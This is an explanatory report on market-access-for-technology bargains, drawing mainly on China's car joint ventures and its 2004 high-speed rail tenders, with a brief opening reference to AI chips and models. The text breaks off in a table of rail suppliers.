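# Market Access in Exchange for Technology: The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI

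## What a market-access bargain is and how it is meant to work

In a market-access bargain, a government lets a foreign firm sell or produce in its market on condition that the firm shares technology. Economists also call this quid pro quo. The country offering its market is the host country, and the firm's home country is the source country. Many developing countries struck such bargains in the 1960s and 1970s, then dropped many of the rules behind them as they opened to trade in the 1980s and 1990s. China continued for longer and had a much larger market to offer, so most of the good evidence comes from China. Interest in these bargains has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because a small number of firms, most of them American, hold the most advanced chips and models, which many other governments want.

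Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, called the bargain a type of tax, "paid in units of technology instead of the local currency". A country with little technology of its own can collect a lot this way and loses little if other countries levy the same tax in return. A small country's demands barely affect how much a multinational spends on new technology, but China's market is big enough that its demands can. The comparison with a tax is imperfect because a government can spend tax money on anything, whereas technology is useful only to a firm that knows how to work with it.

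### The instruments

The usual tool is a cap on foreign ownership. A foreign firm that may own at most half of a local factory needs a local partner, and the two set up a joint venture, a company they own together. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024), a study of Chinese carmaking, counts 38 restricted industries in China with a 50% cap. Vietnam limits foreigners to 49% of any listed company, and the Philippines to 40% of telecoms and utility companies. A cap need not mention technology, because it works indirectly, by placing local managers and engineers inside a factory that runs on foreign know-how.

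When the state is the customer, as it often is for trains or telephone networks, officials can limit a public tender to bidders that team up with a local manufacturer and hand over designs. Sellers of aircraft and weapons often face a looser version, called an offset, in which they agree to place work or share know-how in the buyer's country. Local-content rules require a foreign producer to buy some of its parts locally, which gives it a reason to teach local suppliers. Officials who control licences and approvals can also ask for technology without putting the request in writing, because they can delay a permit.

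The OECD's *International technology transfer policies* places all technology transfer measures on a continuum and aims to identify those most likely to compel firms to disclose valuable know-how. Compelled transfer is hard to distinguish from voluntary transfer because firms also share technology by choice through licensing, research collaboration and joint ventures.

China's 1994 car policy capped foreign ownership of joint ventures at 50% (a limit that lasted until 2022), required each venture to have a research centre, gave incentives to use local parts, and banned assembling cars from imported kits. The government was responding to the disappointing joint ventures of the 1980s. As Bai and colleagues recount, those ventures had no explicit terms on technology transfer. Foreign partners avoided tariffs of 180% or more on finished cars by shipping complete sets of parts for outdated models.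 Local workers put the parts together, and the Chinese side learned very little.

Joint ownership also gave the foreign firm some protection. A firm that builds a factory abroad faces what economists call the hold-up problem: once the factory stands, the host government can tax away the profits or seize the plant, and the firm cannot take its money back out. A local co-owner who would share the loss makes the government less likely to do either. It was the head of General Motors who suggested joint ventures to Chinese officials, in October 1978, but his board vetoed the investment and the company entered China only in 1997.

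### Why the terms are rarely in writing

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised in paragraph 7.3 of the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) that approval to import or invest would not depend on technology transfer, local content, offsets or research done in China. It kept its ownership caps, which became the main channel for demands it could no longer make openly. BMW, for example, entered in 2003 through a 50-50 joint venture. Prescott thought the WTO promise was nearly unenforceable because the negotiations are secret, a firm that wants the market gains nothing by complaining in public, and keeping silent was itself a condition of access.

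Where China did put its terms in writing, other governments could object. According to WTO records, the United States asked China how the research and technology-transfer requirements in its car policy, and similar conditions in its steel policy, were consistent with paragraph 7.3. Most ordinary trade agreements have no equivalent paragraph. In *The Law and Economics of "Forced" Technology Transfer*, the legal scholar Sykes (2021) suggests this is because the effect of technology-transfer requirements on world welfare is unclear, so negotiators lack an obvious case for banning them. He finds a stronger case for a ban in investment agreements that promise foreign investors equal treatment from the moment they seek entry.

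The dispute became a trade war in 2018. That year, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published a report under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices it judges unfair. USTR treated forced technology transfer through ownership limits as a key part of China's system, and the Trump administration used the finding to justify tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. China denied that it forced companies to transfer technology.

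The American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai surveyed its members in April and May 2018, and *U.S. companies in China mostly oppose tariffs, survey shows* (Ruwitch, 2018) reported the results for Reuters. Of 434 firms, 21% said they felt pressure to transfer technology, with much higher shares in aerospace (44%) and chemicals (41%). These are the best-known figures on the subject, but they are an imprecise measure of the pressure. Firms that felt it did not necessarily transfer anything. The sample excludes firms that stayed out of China because of the terms, and firms that signed willingly may not have thought of the terms as pressure. A European survey in January 2019 found a similar level. AP's *More companies in China handing over technology* (2019) reported that one in five firms felt compelled to transfer technology, double the share of two years earlier. The trade war had started in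 between, which may have changed what managers were prepared to call compulsion.

China responded with the National People's Congress' *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since January 2020. Article 22 bars officials from using administrative means to force technology transfer. The law also repealed the old joint-venture statutes, but it kept a "negative list" of sectors where foreigners may invest only on conditions or not at all. *China's New Foreign Investment Law*, by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, answers "Absolutely not" to the question of whether Article 22 settled the dispute with Washington.

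The Phase One trade agreement, which the two governments signed the same month the law took effect, goes further. It covers informal pressure as well as formal requirements, including conditions that officials attach to licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China*. In October 2025 the United States opened an investigation into whether China had kept those commitments, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still listed technology transfer under its own heading among the trade concerns.

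### How knowledge should pass

The foreign firm can transfer some of its knowledge by licensing its patents, handing over blueprints and process manuals, and training the partner's staff. A contract can list these obligations, and a ministry can check that the firm has met them.

Some knowledge also reaches firms that never paid for it, which economists call a knowledge spillover. An engineer leaves the joint venture for a local carmaker, or a parts maker that learned to meet the foreign firm's standards starts selling to other carmakers. In the Chinese car industry, Bai and colleagues found that these informal routes mattered and that patents hardly did, since very few of the industry's patent transfers came from a joint venture. Spillovers to the local partner grew with the number of cars the joint venture had built, but not with the partner's own production experience, which suggests that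 the partner's staff learned by watching. Spillovers were also stronger where the two firms shared suppliers and where more workers changed jobs. The job data come from the LinkedIn profiles of 52,898 people, of whom 617 had moved from a joint venture to a domestic firm. Because this sample is a small share of the workforce and probably includes too many managers, the researchers call their evidence on these channels suggestive.

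Workers who changed jobs also helped carmakers that had no foreign partner, though less. A host government can choose who works with the foreign engineers, but it cannot easily control where the knowledge goes afterwards, and given its goals it may not mind.

Watching matters because much industrial skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. A drawing gives the tolerance of a part, but a machinist needs years at the machine to recognise the sound of a worn tool, and an engineer knows from experience which designs failed and why. A contract clause cannot deliver this knowledge, and the foreign firm can withhold it without breaking the contract by sending fewer or less experienced people.

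How much a firm or country learns from imported technology depends partly on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand and use outside knowledge. This capacity comes from earlier research, training and experience. If two companies receive the same engine drawings, the one that has already tried to design an engine will see which choices were hard, while the other will only be able to follow the instructions. The hosts that most need the technology may therefore gain the least from a bargain, and a host that cuts its own research budget because it is importing technology may learn less from what it imports.

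The local partner may not want to learn either. In Bai and colleagues' account, the Chinese government wanted an industry that could compete abroad, while the state-owned carmakers cared about the current year's production and sales targets. The foreign firms wanted access to the market without losing their technical lead. The carmakers and the foreign firms therefore had little reason to speed up the transfer of know-how.

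### Why a foreign firm agrees

It may seem odd that a firm would help to train its future competitor. A little arithmetic makes it less so.

Let V be the profit that the firm expects from the host market, and L the loss it would suffer if a local rival later grew up around the technology. Let p be the chance of such a rival if the firm signs, and q the chance if it refuses. Signing is then worth V − p × L. Refusing is worth −q × L, because a rival may appear anyway. Signing is the better choice when

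V > (p − q) × L

The firm should not count the whole danger of a rival against the deal, only the *extra* danger that its own signature creates.

In an invented example, V = 2, p = 0.5 and L = 6, with V and L in billions of dollars. If nobody else would supply the technology, q is 0 and the expected loss from signing is 0.5 × 6 = 3. Since 2 is less than 3, the firm refuses. If a competitor would sign in its place, so that q = 0.4, the extra loss falls to (0.5 − 0.4) × 6 = 0.6, and the firm accepts even though the market and the technology have not changed. The firm's decision flips once q passes roughly 0.17, so even a modest suspicion that someone else will sell is enough to make it sign.

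This gives a host country a strong bargaining position if it can play several foreign firms against one another. Each firm may sign because it expects the others to, and together they may create a rival that none of them would have created alone. A source country can try to prevent this with an export control, a rule that forbids the sale or transfer of a technology abroad or requires a licence for it. If all of its firms must refuse the bargain, q falls back towards zero, unless firms in a third country supply the technology instead.

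The parties can also negotiate the size of L. Prescott notes that the Chinese deals generally gave the local partner rights only inside China. Shanghai General Motors could build certain models, but its Chinese co-owner could not sell them in the United States. Patent records are consistent with this. When a Chinese and a foreign firm jointly own a Chinese patent, the Chinese firm's name almost never appears on a matching patent abroad. If such a limit cut L from 6 to 3 in the example, the firm would sign even if q were 0, because the expected loss would be 1.5. Prescott accepts that some technology will leak to countries with looser patent protection.

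The firm can lower p by handing over last decade's model or by keeping at home the engineers who understand the design. If that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected loss is 1.8 and the deal goes through even without a competitor. Many signed bargains should therefore involve technology that the owner can do without.

The formula is crude. Nobody knows p or q in advance. The formula also ignores timing, since V arrives within a few years while L may take twenty, by which time the managers who signed have retired. And it leaves out the possibility that a competitor collects the profit a refusing firm gives up and grows stronger elsewhere, which would make refusing cost more. Both omissions mean that firms have more reason to sign than the formula suggests.

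### How to tell whether a bargain worked

A signed contract and a running factory are little evidence that technology was transferred, as the car kits of the 1980s showed. It is more useful to ask three questions about each case.

One question about any bargain is whether the technology was at the frontier, meaning the most advanced in use anywhere at the time. Older technology can still be worth acquiring, since a country that makes no cars gains from learning to make an old model. But if the owner is about to replace a product, a host country that catches up with it will fall behind again when the replacement arrives.

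Domestic capability is what local firms can do without the foreign partner. Firms first learn to produce a given design, then to adapt it, and finally to design the next generation. Output and exports can be high even at the first step, so they don't show which step local firms have reached. That becomes clear when the foreign partner leaves, or when customers want something that was not in the original designs.

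The hardest question is how much of the gain the bargain caused. Host countries are usually growing fast, training engineers, importing machinery and paying for research at the same time, so local firms would have learned something without the bargain. Chinese carmakers with no foreign partner also improved a great deal, so the progress of the partnered firms overstates what the joint ventures did for them. A fair estimate needs a comparison with similar firms outside the bargain, which is possible in the car industry because it has dozens of producers. In an industry with only one or two local firms, the estimate has to rest on timing and on what local engineers could already do before the foreign firms arrived.

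## Cars: four decades of required joint ventures in China

The car industry offers the best evidence on market-access bargains, because several Chinese carmakers never had a foreign partner and can be compared with those that did. China made about 2,600 passenger cars in 1978 and became the world's largest car market in 2009. Chinese firms now sell electric-car technology to some of the foreign companies that once came to teach them. These sales are not clear evidence that the joint-venture policy worked, because the best-known sellers, such as Xpeng and Leapmotor, were never part of it.

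### Partners that officials chose

American Motors, which made Jeeps, signed the first joint venture with a Beijing carmaker in 1983, after four years of talks, and took 31% of it. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, and six vice premiers approved the deal. The partners had agreed to build obsolete Chinese models, and switched to the Jeep Cherokee only because a vice premier chose it on a visit to American Motors.

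Volkswagen's arrival owed even more to chance. According to Bai and colleagues, Zhou Zijian, the minister in charge of car production, went to Germany in November 1978 to court Daimler-Benz. He noticed that most of the cars on the street were Volkswagens, a brand unknown in China, and made an unplanned trip of some 500 km to the company's headquarters. Six years later Volkswagen took a half share in a new venture in Shanghai. The other owners were a tractor company, a bank's trust arm and a state car corporation. The Chinese partners had no experience of making cars, so nobody seems to have considered which foreign firm's strengths would suit which partner.

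Both ventures mostly assembled imported kits behind high tariffs, and with hardly any competition, neither foreign firm had much reason to bring anything better. Even so, a 1991 internal Chinese report credited the foreign presence with moving the industry ahead by 30 years, according to the Hinrich Foundation (2025), which studies trade. That estimate probably reflects how far behind the industry was at the start as much as what the ventures contributed.

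The government's 1994 policy was meant to correct earlier problems. It required research centres, banned kits and capped foreign ownership at 50%. In the four big ventures formed before 1994, the foreign shares were 31%, 50%, 40% and 30%. Afterwards they were almost always 50%. This was a compromise, because an equal split gave the Chinese side a veto over products and suppliers, while a smaller foreign share might have deterred investors who already feared losing their factories. According to IMD's *What will China disrupt next?*, the policy also limited each foreign company to two joint ventures for any one type of vehicle. Officials often decided where a company would build and with whom.

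China's entry into the WTO brought competition. Tariffs on finished cars fell to 25% by 2006, and sales of new passenger vehicles rose from 0.85 million in 2001 to 24.7 million in 2017. The local partners shared in the profits. However, the joint ventures usually sold modified versions of the foreign firm's existing models, as Caixin's *China's EV Whiz Kids Are Flipping the Script on Joint Ventures* (2024) explains. In 2004, 98% of the cars produced by SAIC, Volkswagen's partner in Shanghai, and its ventures were General Motors or Volkswagen models, and Chinese engineers had developed the other 2%.

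That year the government made local brands an explicit goal and offered tax incentives for research. SAIC launched its Roewe brand in 2006, and First Auto Works (FAW), a partner of Volkswagen and Toyota, launched Besturn. Dongfeng, which had several foreign partners, followed in 2009. All three entered a market where buyers had spent two decades learning to trust foreign brands. In 2016 testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, the political scientist Crystal Chang called this the "fatal flaw" of the strategy (*China's 13th Five-Year Plan*). China's leaders had not thought to require the ventures to sell their cars under new Chinese names.

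The foreign partners did not want to help with exports either, since Chinese-made cars would have competed with their own in other markets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Rise of China's Auto Industry* (2009) observed that the Chinese firms most eager to export were those without strong ties to a foreign carmaker. It expected them to struggle to meet safety and emission standards in rich countries because they lacked those ties.

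### Whether the partners learned anything

A joint venture builds the foreign firm's cars, so anything the local partner learned from the bargain should show up in the cars it makes on its own. Bai and colleagues looked for this learning in surveys by J.D. Power, a market research firm that questioned buyers of new cars in more than 50 Chinese cities each year from 2001 to 2014. One survey counted the problems that owners had in the first 90 days, from engines that would not start to broken cup holders. Another, which began in 2003, measured how well owners liked the car. Together, the surveys provide scores for each model on nineteen aspects of quality, and they cover models that account for over 90% of sales. About 110 owners rated each model in 2014.

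The plain defect counts, in problems per 100 cars, were these:

| Who made the car | 2001–03 | 2014 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 | 66% |
| Local firms with a foreign partner | 485 | 123 | 75% |
| Local firms without one | 348 | 133 | 62% |

All the carmakers improved a great deal. The partnered firms started well behind the unpartnered ones and finished slightly ahead, but this is only weak evidence in favour of joint ventures. The 2003 survey covered just four models from each kind of local firm, and a carmaker with 485 problems has more easy ones to fix than a carmaker with 348. All of the partnered firms were state-owned, whereas the others included private companies. A before-and-after comparison is also impossible, because the partners did not launch their own cars until after their joint ventures had started.

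So the researchers asked more narrowly whether a local firm became good at the particular things its foreign partner was good at. The BMWs that Brilliance helped to build had strong engines, and the Toyotas that FAW helped to build had better interiors. If know-how passed through ownership ties, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's own cars relatively good interiors, whatever each firm's overall quality.

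To test this, they first measured each model's relative strengths. From a model's score for its engine, for example, they removed the model's overall quality that year and the typical engine score that year for cars of the same type. A mediocre small sedan with an unusually good engine for its type would therefore have a relative strength in engines. Better management that improves every part of a car would not count as a relative strength. They then paired every local model with every joint-venture model on sale in the same year and measured how closely their strengths matched. Of the 13,946 pairs, 723 linked a local firm with its own joint venture.

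Joint ventures and their local partners made models of similar quality, but the similarity was small. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the partner's own model of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other local firms' models did. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that when a joint venture's engines rise from the 50th percentile to the 84th, its partner's engines rise from the 50th to about the 54th. The figure for two models built by the same joint venture was 0.584, so the link between partners was about 17% as strong.

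Because the effect is small, other factors could explain it, and the study tests several. The match between partners' strengths was strongest for ventures formed before 2000, when officials chose the partners and local firms had no record of making cars. This counts against the idea that foreign firms picked partners with similar strengths. The match also held between partners in different provinces, which counts against neighbouring factories having picked up the same habits. Household surveys gave no sign that buyers saw the partners' cars as close alternatives, as might be expected if the partners were chasing the same customers. A local firm might also have invested in engines to profit from its link with BMW, but better-known ties did not go with closer matches. In a consumer survey, 74% of people recognised the tie between BMW and Brilliance, and only 7% recognised the tie between Peugeot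 Citroën and Changan. Finally, the researchers shuffled the partnerships among models at random 300 times, and only about 3% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one.

The estimated effect was 0.145 for ventures formed before 2000 and indistinguishable from zero for those formed later. When the ventures are grouped by age instead, the effect appears only in those more than ten years old. Era and age are hard to separate because the data end in 2014, so the old ventures are also the early ones. But within individual partnerships, the partners' cars grew more alike over time, which points to age as the explanation. A government that signs such a deal should probably not expect much from it within a decade.

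Workers and suppliers seem to have carried part of the knowledge. Among people who left a joint venture for a local carmaker, 27.2% went to the venture's own partner, against the 9.3% that random moves would produce. Partners' models also had 12 parts suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for unconnected pairs. By the researchers' arithmetic, the extra job moves explain 34% of the effect and the extra shared suppliers 14%. Neither number is firm. An earlier version of the paper, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, put the two shares at up to 54% and up to 65%, and firms that exchange many workers may be alike in other ways too. Formal deals mattered much less. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture. (These records leave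 out licences that a foreign parent gave to its own venture, so they do not show how much technology went *into* the ventures.)

### What the 8.3% measures

The study's best-known figure is easy to misread. In the published abstract, Bai and colleagues attribute to ownership ties "8.3 percent of the quality improvement experienced by affiliated domestic models" between 2001 and 2014. Affiliated models are those that a local partner made under its own brand. The study compares them with the cars of local firms that had no foreign partner.

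The sum behind it is short. Partnered firms' cars had 498 defects per 100 in 2001, and joint-venture cars averaged 179 over the whole period. The researchers assumed that a partner closes 9.8% of that gap through its ownership tie:

(498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31 fewer defects

Partnered firms cut their defects by 375, but the method counts only 31 of these (8.3%), the reduction beyond what an unpartnered firm achieved. It deliberately excludes the other 344. Some of those came from improvements unrelated to foreign firms, such as better machinery and more experienced staff. Others may well have come from foreign firms through routes open to the whole industry, such as hiring and shared suppliers.

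The figure also depends on the assumption that learning is proportional to the gap. If the 0.145 for older ventures applied to all ventures, the same calculation would give 46 defects and about 12%. The earlier version of the paper, which used a different starting year and method, estimated gains of 3.8% to 12.7% in quality and 1.0% to 3.5% in the partners' profits, and called the overall effects modest. This evidence supports only a rough answer of about a tenth.

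Whether 8.3% is a fair measure of the policy's effect depends on what the government would have done otherwise. If the alternative to required joint ventures was to keep foreign carmakers out, 8.3% greatly understates the effect, because it leaves out everything that firms without a foreign partner learned from the foreign presence. If the alternative was to let foreign carmakers in without a partner, most of those wider benefits would have come anyway, and 8.3% is closer to correct. It might even be too high. Bai and colleagues point out that foreign firms may bring better technology when they own most or all of the factory, since they have less to fear from a partner who is also a competitor. They did not try to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

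Duarte, who summarised the study for Harvard's Center for International Development, argues that the modest gains cast doubt on the idea that developing countries need such rules and make rich countries' fears of massive coerced losses look overdone. The second conclusion needs some care, because foreign firms can also lose technology through industry-wide routes, which the figure excludes.

A firm can reduce defects such as rattles and faulty switches without improving its engineering, by copying how its partner runs an assembly line. That is mostly the first step of domestic capability, producing a given design. Sabrina Howell's 2018 study of the same industry looked at something closer to the second step, adapting a design. When China tightened its fuel-economy rules, a carmaker could comply by fitting better engines or by selling smaller and weaker cars. Howell found that local firms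 tended to switch to lighter, cheaper and less powerful models, while the foreign brands made in China did not. Local firms with joint ventures downgraded their cars more than those without.

The two studies don't really contradict each other, because one compares particular strengths within a car and the other compares how whole firms responded to a rule demanding technology they lacked. A Chinese partner could learn how BMW assembles engines and still be unable to design an efficient one, particularly if most of its income came from products that BMW or Toyota had designed. Howell's comparison is more likely to reflect other differences between the groups, above all state ownership, so it is weaker evidence that joint ventures *caused* the poor response. But it addresses what Chinese planners cared about, which was whether their firms could manage without foreign partners. *Learning through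 the international joint venture* (Nam, 2014) similarly concludes that such ventures only partly build local capability when the gap between the partners is large.

### Why the electric leaders came from outside

Planners in the 1990s wanted two or three big companies to dominate the industry, and they expected these to be state-owned groups with foreign partners. As late as 2019, analysts were saying that the big state-owned groups had no competitive brands of their own. Private firms such as Geely and BYD grew outside the plan, with money from local banks and stock markets. By 2009 China had roughly 145 car producers, most of them too small to be efficient. Planners had wanted to avoid this fragmentation, but it left room for firms that the central government had not chosen. Chen and Tang's *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't* compares the car industry with high-speed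 rail, with policy coordination as a central theme.

Part of the explanation is that a state-owned group that received half the profits from Volkswagens or Toyotas had a good income without designing anything. Its managers were judged on sales rather than inventions. When China announced the end of the cap, a comment issued by Cornell University described an active debate in the country about the "perverse incentives" of protecting these firms for so long. Firms like Geely and BYD had no such income and had to sell cars under their own names from the start, usually cheap ones.

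The switch from petrol to electric cars mattered at least as much. Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi and became science minister in 2007, reportedly persuaded China's leaders that local firms would never catch up in petrol engines but could lead in electric cars. The consultant Michael Dunne, in The Wire China's *Michael Dunne on China JVs and Electric Vehicle Startups* (2021), describes Wan as wanting to escape a "game of catch up forever". Foreign firms had a century of tacit knowledge about combustion and wear in petrol engines, and they kept improving it. Their lead in electric cars was much smaller.

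*Wins and Losses*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, judges the technology-transfer strategy in petrol cars "far less successful" than the later policy for electric ones, and attributes the difference largely to the technology. Batteries are modular, they become cheaper and better as factories make more of them, and no small group of companies controls the key patents. Demand was still low, so foreign rivals had not yet built strong positions. BYD, which began as a battery maker, already understood the most expensive part of the car.

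Government support also helped. Estimates put central government support for electric cars at $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, including rebates for buyers, tax exemptions, research grants and public purchases. The subsidy rules favoured Chinese carmakers and Chinese batteries. One study that CSIS reviews attributes over half of the electric cars sold from 2015 to 2018 to subsidies. But subsidies cannot explain why private firms did best, since the state-owned groups were also eligible. Subsidies also do not guarantee success, as fuel-cell cars qualified for the same kinds and failed.

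The joint ventures missed the shift to electric cars even though officials had pushed them to make it. Around 2010, according to Dunne, officials told foreign carmakers that they would have to set up new electric-car ventures if they wanted to stay in the market. The government was in effect repeating the old bargain, but with a technology that the foreign firms had barely developed themselves. Later rules had mixed effects. *Directed Technical Change Under Regulation* (Dustmann and Zhang, 2025) finds that China's dual-credit policy, which manages credits for fuel consumption and for electric cars together, made electric cars cheaper relative to petrol ones. But while small firms cut their petrol production to avoid the obligations, larger firms expanded theirs by comparison.

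By 2024 electric cars made up 41% of the Chinese market, up from 5.4% in 2020. BYD had 34% of electric sales and Geely 8%. SAIC and Changan, which both had joint ventures with foreign firms, still had 7% and 6%. Both also ranked among China's leading car exporters, behind Chery. Petrol cars still made up 78% of China's car exports in 2024, so the long effort to learn petrol technology had some commercial value.

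Carmakers outside the joint ventures could also learn from foreign carmakers. They hired from the same pool of engineers as the joint ventures and bought from many of the same suppliers, and Bai and colleagues found that workers who changed jobs spread knowledge to firms without foreign partners. The success of BYD and Geely shows that a local carmaker did not need a foreign co-owner to benefit from foreign know-how.

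### Tesla and the end of the cap

In 2018 China set out a timetable for dropping its limits on foreign ownership. According to *Accelerating innovation in China's automobility sector* (Tse, 2018), the cap would end for electric cars that year, for commercial vehicles in 2020 and for all passenger cars in 2022. China also dropped the limit of two joint ventures per foreign company.

Tesla was the first to use the new freedom. It received permission for a wholly owned company in 2018 and opened its Shanghai plant in 2019. According to the Hinrich Foundation, Tesla first promised to advance technology in China's electric-car supply chain and to export much of what it made, so the government was still trading market access for technology, but without requiring a local partner. By 2022 the plant produced 56% of all Teslas and exported about 40% of its cars.

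The terms suggest officials had learned that knowledge can spread without a Chinese company owning half the factory, through suppliers who have to meet Tesla's standards and engineers who later change jobs. A foreign firm also has less reason to keep its newest methods at home when it owns the whole plant. This fits the study of the petrol era, which predicted that ending the cap would do little harm to local carmakers because knowledge would still spread through hiring and shared suppliers.

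It is hard to say how much Tesla sped up China's shift to electric cars. Electric sales took off soon after its plant opened, but local firms had been building batteries for years, and the government was tying its support to better performance and pushing every carmaker to make electric cars. There is also no comparison group for a single factory. Tesla's wholly owned plant did not crowd out local rivals, however. In 2024 Tesla had 6% of China's electric-car sales, less than a fifth of BYD's share, and was the only foreign brand in the top ten.

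China dropped its most disputed rule, the joint-venture requirement, at about the time its own carmakers stopped needing the protection. The change came late for the older foreign companies. BMW agreed to pay Brilliance $4.1 billion to raise its share of their venture from 50% to 75%, but most others kept their existing arrangements. Foreign brands' share of the Chinese market fell from 64% in 2020 to 35% in 2024, so foreign companies had less and less to gain from buying out a partner. Some left, including Mitsubishi, which announced in October 2023 that it was pulling out of its venture with the Guangzhou carmaker GAC after falling sales and fierce competition from electric and hybrid cars (East Asia Forum, 2023).

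### Foreign carmakers as buyers

Volkswagen, which had come to Shanghai in 1984 to supply technology, later invested $700 million in the Chinese electric-car start-up Xpeng. According to Caixin's *How Are Multinational Automakers Fighting to Regain Market Share in China* (2025), Volkswagen also formed ventures with the Chinese chip designer Horizon Robotics, while Mazda and Audi developed electric cars on Chinese platforms. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, bought about a fifth of Leapmotor in 2023 and took 51% of a company that sells Leapmotor's cars outside China.

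The clearest evidence of what these buyers get concerns speed. Volkswagen and Xpeng together built a new electronic architecture, the system of computers and software that controls a car. The Standard's *Joint venture in reverse* reports that the head of Volkswagen's software company in China told reporters in 2026 that the work took 18 months and would have taken "at least three to four years" in Germany. He had an interest in praising the partnership, but Volkswagen would be unlikely to advertise this comparison unless it were roughly true.

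This is the third step on the scale of domestic capability. Xpeng could not have learned from Volkswagen how to build something that Volkswagen was slower to build. For petrol cars, there is little sign that any of the big state-owned partners reached that step while the cap was in force. Neither Xpeng nor Leapmotor ever had to share a factory with a foreign carmaker, so we can learn a lot from the purchases about the electric-car industry but little about the joint-venture rule. The deals with older partners are a partial exception. Mazda's electric cars draw on Changan's technology and Audi's on SAIC's, so some of the state-owned groups now have technology to offer that they lacked in 2004.

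Volkswagen is buying what Chinese customers want, such as software, driver assistance and short development times, and is paying partly to stay in the market. These purchases do not mean that foreign firms have fallen behind in everything. Their bargaining position has changed most. In the 1980s they traded their designs for access to Chinese buyers, whereas they now pay for Chinese designs to keep that access, although no regulation requires them to.

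Chinese carmakers have begun to offer their technology to foreign companies. In August 2026 Geely was proposing "reverse joint ventures", in which its technology and staff would help foreign companies develop cars faster in export markets, according to The Drive's *China Flips the Script, Offering to Help Western Automakers Build Cars Faster* (2026). Some governments, including some in Europe, have started to ask Chinese investors for technology in return for market access.

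## High-speed rail: the 2004 tenders and what followed

Chinese officials who wanted car technology had to deal with dozens of carmakers and the city governments behind them, but trains had a single buyer, the Ministry of Railways. The ministry ran the network, planned new lines and chose the trains, and in 2004 it used that position to obtain designs from several foreign manufacturers at once. By 2015 Chinese firms had a 350 km/h train built to Chinese standards, and by 2022 China had 42,000 km of high-speed line, about 61% of the world's total. The rail bargain has a much better reputation than the car ventures, but it does not fully explain this progress. Chinese engineers had worked on fast trains for a decade before the tenders, and the government spent heavily on railways and research afterwards.

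### Chinese trains before the tenders

In the mid-1990s the ministry leased a fast train from the Swedish firm ADtranz, ran it between Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and tried to learn from it. The train became expensive to maintain, and the ministry did not order more. Between 1999 and 2001 Chinese factories built their own prototypes. One of these, the Blue Arrow, entered regular service, but the factories made only eight.

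The most ambitious Chinese design was the China Star, which reached 321 km/h in trials. According to *Heading Off Track*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, which is very critical of Chinese industrial policy, the train needed repairs more often than international standards allow, and its bearings overheated at top speed. Less than two years after planning began, the ministry called the core technology immature and quietly dropped the train.

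Zhang Shuguang, who spoke for the ministry, later said that Chinese engineers might have needed more than ten years to catch up on their own. He was defending a decision the ministry had already made, and nobody knows how a second or third version of the China Star would have turned out. The China Star's failure probably helped with what came next, because it gave Chinese engineers an ability to absorb foreign technology that Volkswagen's first partners in Shanghai had lacked.

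### How the ministry bargained

Liu Zhijun, the new railway minister, decided in 2003 to import high-speed rail technology. He could have bought one complete foreign system, as Taiwan did with Japanese bullet trains, but the government also wanted to develop a domestic train industry. Buying from several suppliers kept China from depending on one country.

The ministry opened bidding for 200 km/h trains on 17 June 2004. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) describes the terms. Before bidding, a foreign company had to sign a technology-transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer, and the bidding company had to be registered in China. The finished trains had to carry a Chinese brand, the condition planners had failed to impose on the car ventures. The State Council, China's cabinet, also demanded that the transfer include later improvements to the technology.

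Because foreign firms needed a Chinese partner to bid, the Chinese side had two chances to bargain. Nearly all the possible partners belonged to two state-owned groups, CSR and CNR, which the ministry had controlled directly until 2000. Siemens and Alstom both offered their trains to CNR's factory in Changchun, which bid with Alstom. A potential partner could therefore reject a foreign firm before the ministry had compared any prices.

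The ministry also worked to keep enough bidders in the competition. Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo, two makers of Japan's bullet trains, refused to sell their technology, so the ministry turned to Kawasaki, which agreed over the objections of other Japanese companies. When Chinese internet users called for a boycott of Japanese train makers over Japan's wartime atrocities, the ministry kept Kawasaki in the bidding because excluding the Japanese would weaken competition.

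Finally, Chen and Tang, who credit the ministry with most of the industry's success, describe an evaluation system that mainly tested whether the Chinese firms had acquired the technology. If they had not, the ministry would refuse to pay for the trains. This gave the foreign firm a reason to send good teachers, an incentive the car ventures never provided. The ministry could do this only because it both bought the trains and evaluated what the Chinese firms had learned.

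By Chinese accounts, Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train and a technology transfer fee of €390 million, and left as many as 50 items in the tender unanswered. DW's *Germany Loses out in Chinese Railway Upgrade* (August 2004) reported that the ministry had accepted no German bid, while Alstom, Bombardier and Kawasaki all won contracts. *People's Daily* later alleged that Siemens's share price collapsed and that the company fired its negotiators. The share-price claim seems unlikely, since Siemens's transport business brought in at most about 15% of its revenue even in the 2010s.

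Siemens came back in 2005, when the ministry wanted faster trains. Chen and Tang report that the price fell to 250 million yuan per train and the transfer fee to €80 million. The lower price saved 6 billion yuan on an order of 60 trains, and the fee had fallen by almost 80%. Officials had reason to play up these savings, but the fee at least is plausible. €80 million was then roughly 760 million yuan, and Kawasaki's contract valued its technology transfer at 600 million. The ministry had probably forced Siemens down to the going rate.

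The four suppliers ended up with similar deals:

| Foreign firm | Main Chinese partner | Trains | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alstom (France) | Changchun (CNR) | 60 | €620 million |
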